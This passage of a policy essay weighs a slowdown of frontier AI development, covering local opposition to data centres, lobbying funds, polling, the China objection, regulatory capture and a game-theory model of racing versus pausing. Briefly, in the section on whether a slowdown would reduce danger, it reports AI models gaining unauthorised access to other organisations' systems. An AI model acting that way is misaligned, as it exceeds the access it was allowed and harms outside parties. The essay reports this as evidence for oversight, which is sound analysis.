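The growth of AI also imposes concentrated costs on people who live near data centres. Suppose a new centre adds $15 a month to the electricity bills of 200,000 households. Each household loses $180 a year, far more than the $10 at stake for each person in the earlier example of a safety rule. The neighbours can also meet in one hall and put pressure on one council. Olson's argument about why the public rarely organises for safer technology therefore also explains why a town might organise against a data centre.

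Opposition to new data centres became an issue for candidates of both parties before the November 2026 midterms. Amodei sees this opposition largely as an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. He thinks AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices, and Anthropic has promised to do so. This would remove one concentrated cost and give neighbours one less reason to organise.

Local opposition to data centres is a poor way to make AI safer. A council can't easily tell whether a data centre will train a dangerous model or help people edit photographs, and a company that meets resistance can build elsewhere. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and progress might slow, but the most careful companies would slow along with the rest.

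AI companies and their backers also spend money on politics. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, as an example of the industry's campaign against regulation. On the other side, Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for the legislation it proposed in June.

A fund's win rate is weak evidence of whether its money can overcome public opinion, because the fund can choose candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose it supports 100 candidates, of whom 90 hold safe seats and have a 98% chance of winning each, while the other ten are in even races. About 93 would win without its help. If its money raises the chances of the ten from 50% to 60%, about 94 win. The fund can then advertise a 94% success rate, although its money changed the result in only about one race.

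Giving to candidates who are likely to win anyway can still benefit the fund. The donations may give it access to people who will write the rules, and other politicians may avoid the subject of AI for fear of attracting the fund's attention. Election results would not show either effect. A close race in which AI was a prominent issue would better test whether the fund can persuade voters, though the candidates' own strengths and weaknesses could decide any single race.

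Polls suggest that the public favours caution. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, but other surveys have also found widespread concern. The institute's poll does not measure how much people would give up for caution, because its question does not mention sacrifices such as higher prices or delayed medicines. Such sacrifices can weaken support, as in Germany, where voters wanted to leave coal earlier but became less supportive as the cost to households rose.

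### Whether a slowdown would reduce the danger

AI companies' own failures are the best evidence that they need more time. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents had been doing. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If companies need months to notice such behaviour and new models arrive every few months, they may build a new model before they understand its predecessor.

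A slowdown might also be more practical than the large number of AI users suggests. According to Alberto, two American companies dominate the frontier, so an agreement could begin with very few parties. A small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, which would help inspectors find out who could train a large model. By contrast, diplomats negotiating over leaded petrol had to deal with refineries all over the world.

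Opponents can argue that a slowdown would cause many deaths that nobody would trace to it, because people would die of diseases that AI could have helped cure sooner. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If better AI would save 2 million lives a year, postponing it by one year would mean 2 million more deaths. If losing control of AI would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it loses only if it lowered the probability of losing control by more than 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000.

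Many people who fear AI would consider one in 4,000 a very low threshold. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety testing, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But a slowdown meets the threshold only if companies use the time well, and nobody has shown how much safer a year of research would make AI.

The China objection is more serious. If American companies waited a year and less careful Chinese companies overtook them, the world would lose a year of benefits and face more danger. Amodei replies that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions and that export controls can preserve it. His reply works for a short delay, but a one-year lead would not last through a three-year slowdown unless China slowed down too.

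### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

David Sacks, an investor who formerly directed Trump's AI policy, accused Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning the use of rules to protect established companies from newer rivals. He also said that AI companies want to slow down because they would have to pay enormous damages if their products helped someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him as saying that companies frightened of a model can hold it back themselves and "stop pretending" that they need permission.

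Anthropic is an interested party. It was preparing to go public when Amodei published the September essay, and it did so in November. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it was then ahead of OpenAI and had reported two profitable quarters in a row. A company in the lead benefits if every company agrees to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may also be right about the danger, just as the bootleggers and Baptists of the CFC case could both benefit from the same law.

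Some facts don't fit Sacks's explanation well. Musk and Hassabis supported the call even though they run competitors that would have liked to catch up. Anthropic would also find it harder to pay for its computing agreements if better models arrived later. Amodei's November outline would leave companies liable for careless harm, so it does not offer the protection that Sacks suspected they wanted. The outline could still favour large companies if testing costs the same for everyone. A company with $20 billion in sales could easily pay for a $20 million audit, but one with $10 million in sales could not.

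Sacks's advice to slow down unilaterally ignores what competitors would do. A company that holds back a model for six months loses customers to one that doesn't, and the dangerous technology still arrives. DuPont faced the same problem with CFCs, which other producers could have kept selling.

Karpf accepts that a commercial race can produce terrible outcomes, but he objects to letting the people who run the race decide its speed. The 1925 pause in leaded petrol sales, which depended on the seller's goodwill, supports his objection.

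Rosenbacke and colleagues make the objection more precise. They say that at most companies today, an outside evaluator can ask questions, give warnings or publish a report, but can't prevent a release. The evaluators whom Amodei invited into Anthropic would therefore provide better information but leave the decision with him. His June proposal goes some way towards meeting Karpf's objection, because it would let the government block a model that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe plane.

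Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with smaller steps that a company can take alone, such as publishing the name of the person responsible for each major decision and comparing the time spent building a model with the time spent checking it. These steps would make it harder for a company to claim afterwards that nobody had known about a warning, though they would not slow anyone down by themselves.

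### Why restraint may become harder each year

Barnett asks whether governments could still stop AI later, leaving aside whether they should stop it now. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. In the system he describes, governments would ban training above a set amount of computing power, gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres and check that the others comply. People could keep using existing models.

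A limit on training is much easier to enforce than a limit on use. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, no government can be sure that a rival has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore rates creating such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of this improvement range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 1,000 times as much computing power as an unmonitored group of chips can supply. The unmonitored group could train it after about six years at the slowest estimated rate, or in less than two at the fastest. A treaty limit that looks safe at the start may therefore be useless by the time every country has ratified it.

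Even if a limit still worked, it would be politically harder to impose. As armies, businesses and ordinary people come to rely on AI, the immediate drawbacks of restraint become more obvious. Companies invest on the assumption that models will keep improving, and some people may grow attached to AI companions. Meanwhile, AI companies get richer and can lobby more, perhaps using their own models to persuade voters. Barnett expects their influence to worsen the problem of dependence. His argument resembles Callander's description of a race between an industry and its regulator.

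Barnett judges that governments could reverse company influence but would find public dependence difficult to reverse. He doesn't measure either one, and he admits that job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI. Opposition to data centres suggests that wider use doesn't always bring wider support. A rule that left existing models alone would also disrupt few of the habits people had already formed.

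Barnett argues for keeping the option of restraint open, since nobody can identify the point of no return beforehand. He recommends that governments track advanced chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. He calls the costs relatively small. This is fair if the comparison is with a halt, but chip sellers and small firms would bear most of the costs, so they have reason to object now.

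### When rival states would both choose to wait

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that whether a country does best by racing depends on how bad a loss of control would be. Many critics assume that racing is each country's best choice, whatever its rival does. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which supports a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, but the team sets out its assumptions clearly enough for others to test.

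Their model has two states, each of which can race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1. A state that loses safely gets less, and nothing at all if the winner takes everything. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state will pause when its rival pauses if

cost of disaster > (winner's advantage ÷ risk from racing) × boost from racing × rival's chance of winning − 1

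The boost is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the speed gained by racing. The rival's chance of winning is its chance if both states paused. When two equal states compete for a winner-take-all prize and the boost is 0.78, the right side is (1 ÷ 0.15) × 0.78 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. Each state will then join a pause if it thinks a disaster would be more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. A similar formula shows when a state would pause even if its rival raced.

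| Situation | Cost above which it pauses if the rival pauses | Cost above which it pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, winner's advantage 30% smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, less certainty about who would win | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 80% chance of winning | About 0 | 2.9 |
| Follower with a 20% chance of winning | 3.1 | 14.8 |

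Suppose two equal states both rate the harm from a disaster at 5. Each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, but would race if it didn't, so diplomacy and inspections could change the outcome. If both rated the harm at 1, trust wouldn't help, because each would race even if the other paused.

A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. In the example with an 80% leader, both states race if the cost is below 2.9. Between 2.9 and 3.1 the leader pauses while the follower races, and above 3.1 both pause. This complicates Amodei's plan because export controls that widen the American lead also make China less willing to join a pause. But above a cost of 3.1 the leader will pause whatever the follower does, so the two no longer need to trust each other.

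The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that racing makes a state faster only to the extent that it makes AI less safe. If racing gave the same boost with only a 1% risk of disaster, two equal states would pause together only if they thought a disaster was at least about 38 times as bad as a safe victory was good. The paper takes its 15% figure from surveys of experts and acknowledges that such estimates are very uncertain.

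Under the model's "moratorium", two states that pause still go on to develop superintelligence, only more slowly and with no risk of disaster. This is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a ban, and it assumes that extra time makes AI perfectly safe. The model also treats each state as one person making one decision, whereas real leaders face elections and lobbyists and can change course when they see what a rival is doing. Roussel and colleagues say that self-interest may be necessary for an agreement but is not enough, since states would also need ways to verify it.

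Whether leaders race depends in practice on how they perceive the danger. Roussel and colleagues believe concern is rising, and cite the 2023 pause letter, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025. At the signing of the White House accord, he predicted "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A leader who believes this, and also believes AI won't escape control, will race under almost any version of the model.

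The White House has nevertheless taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not limit either country's research, but if both governments learned of more cases like the one at Hugging Face, they might revise their estimates of how much a race could harm them.
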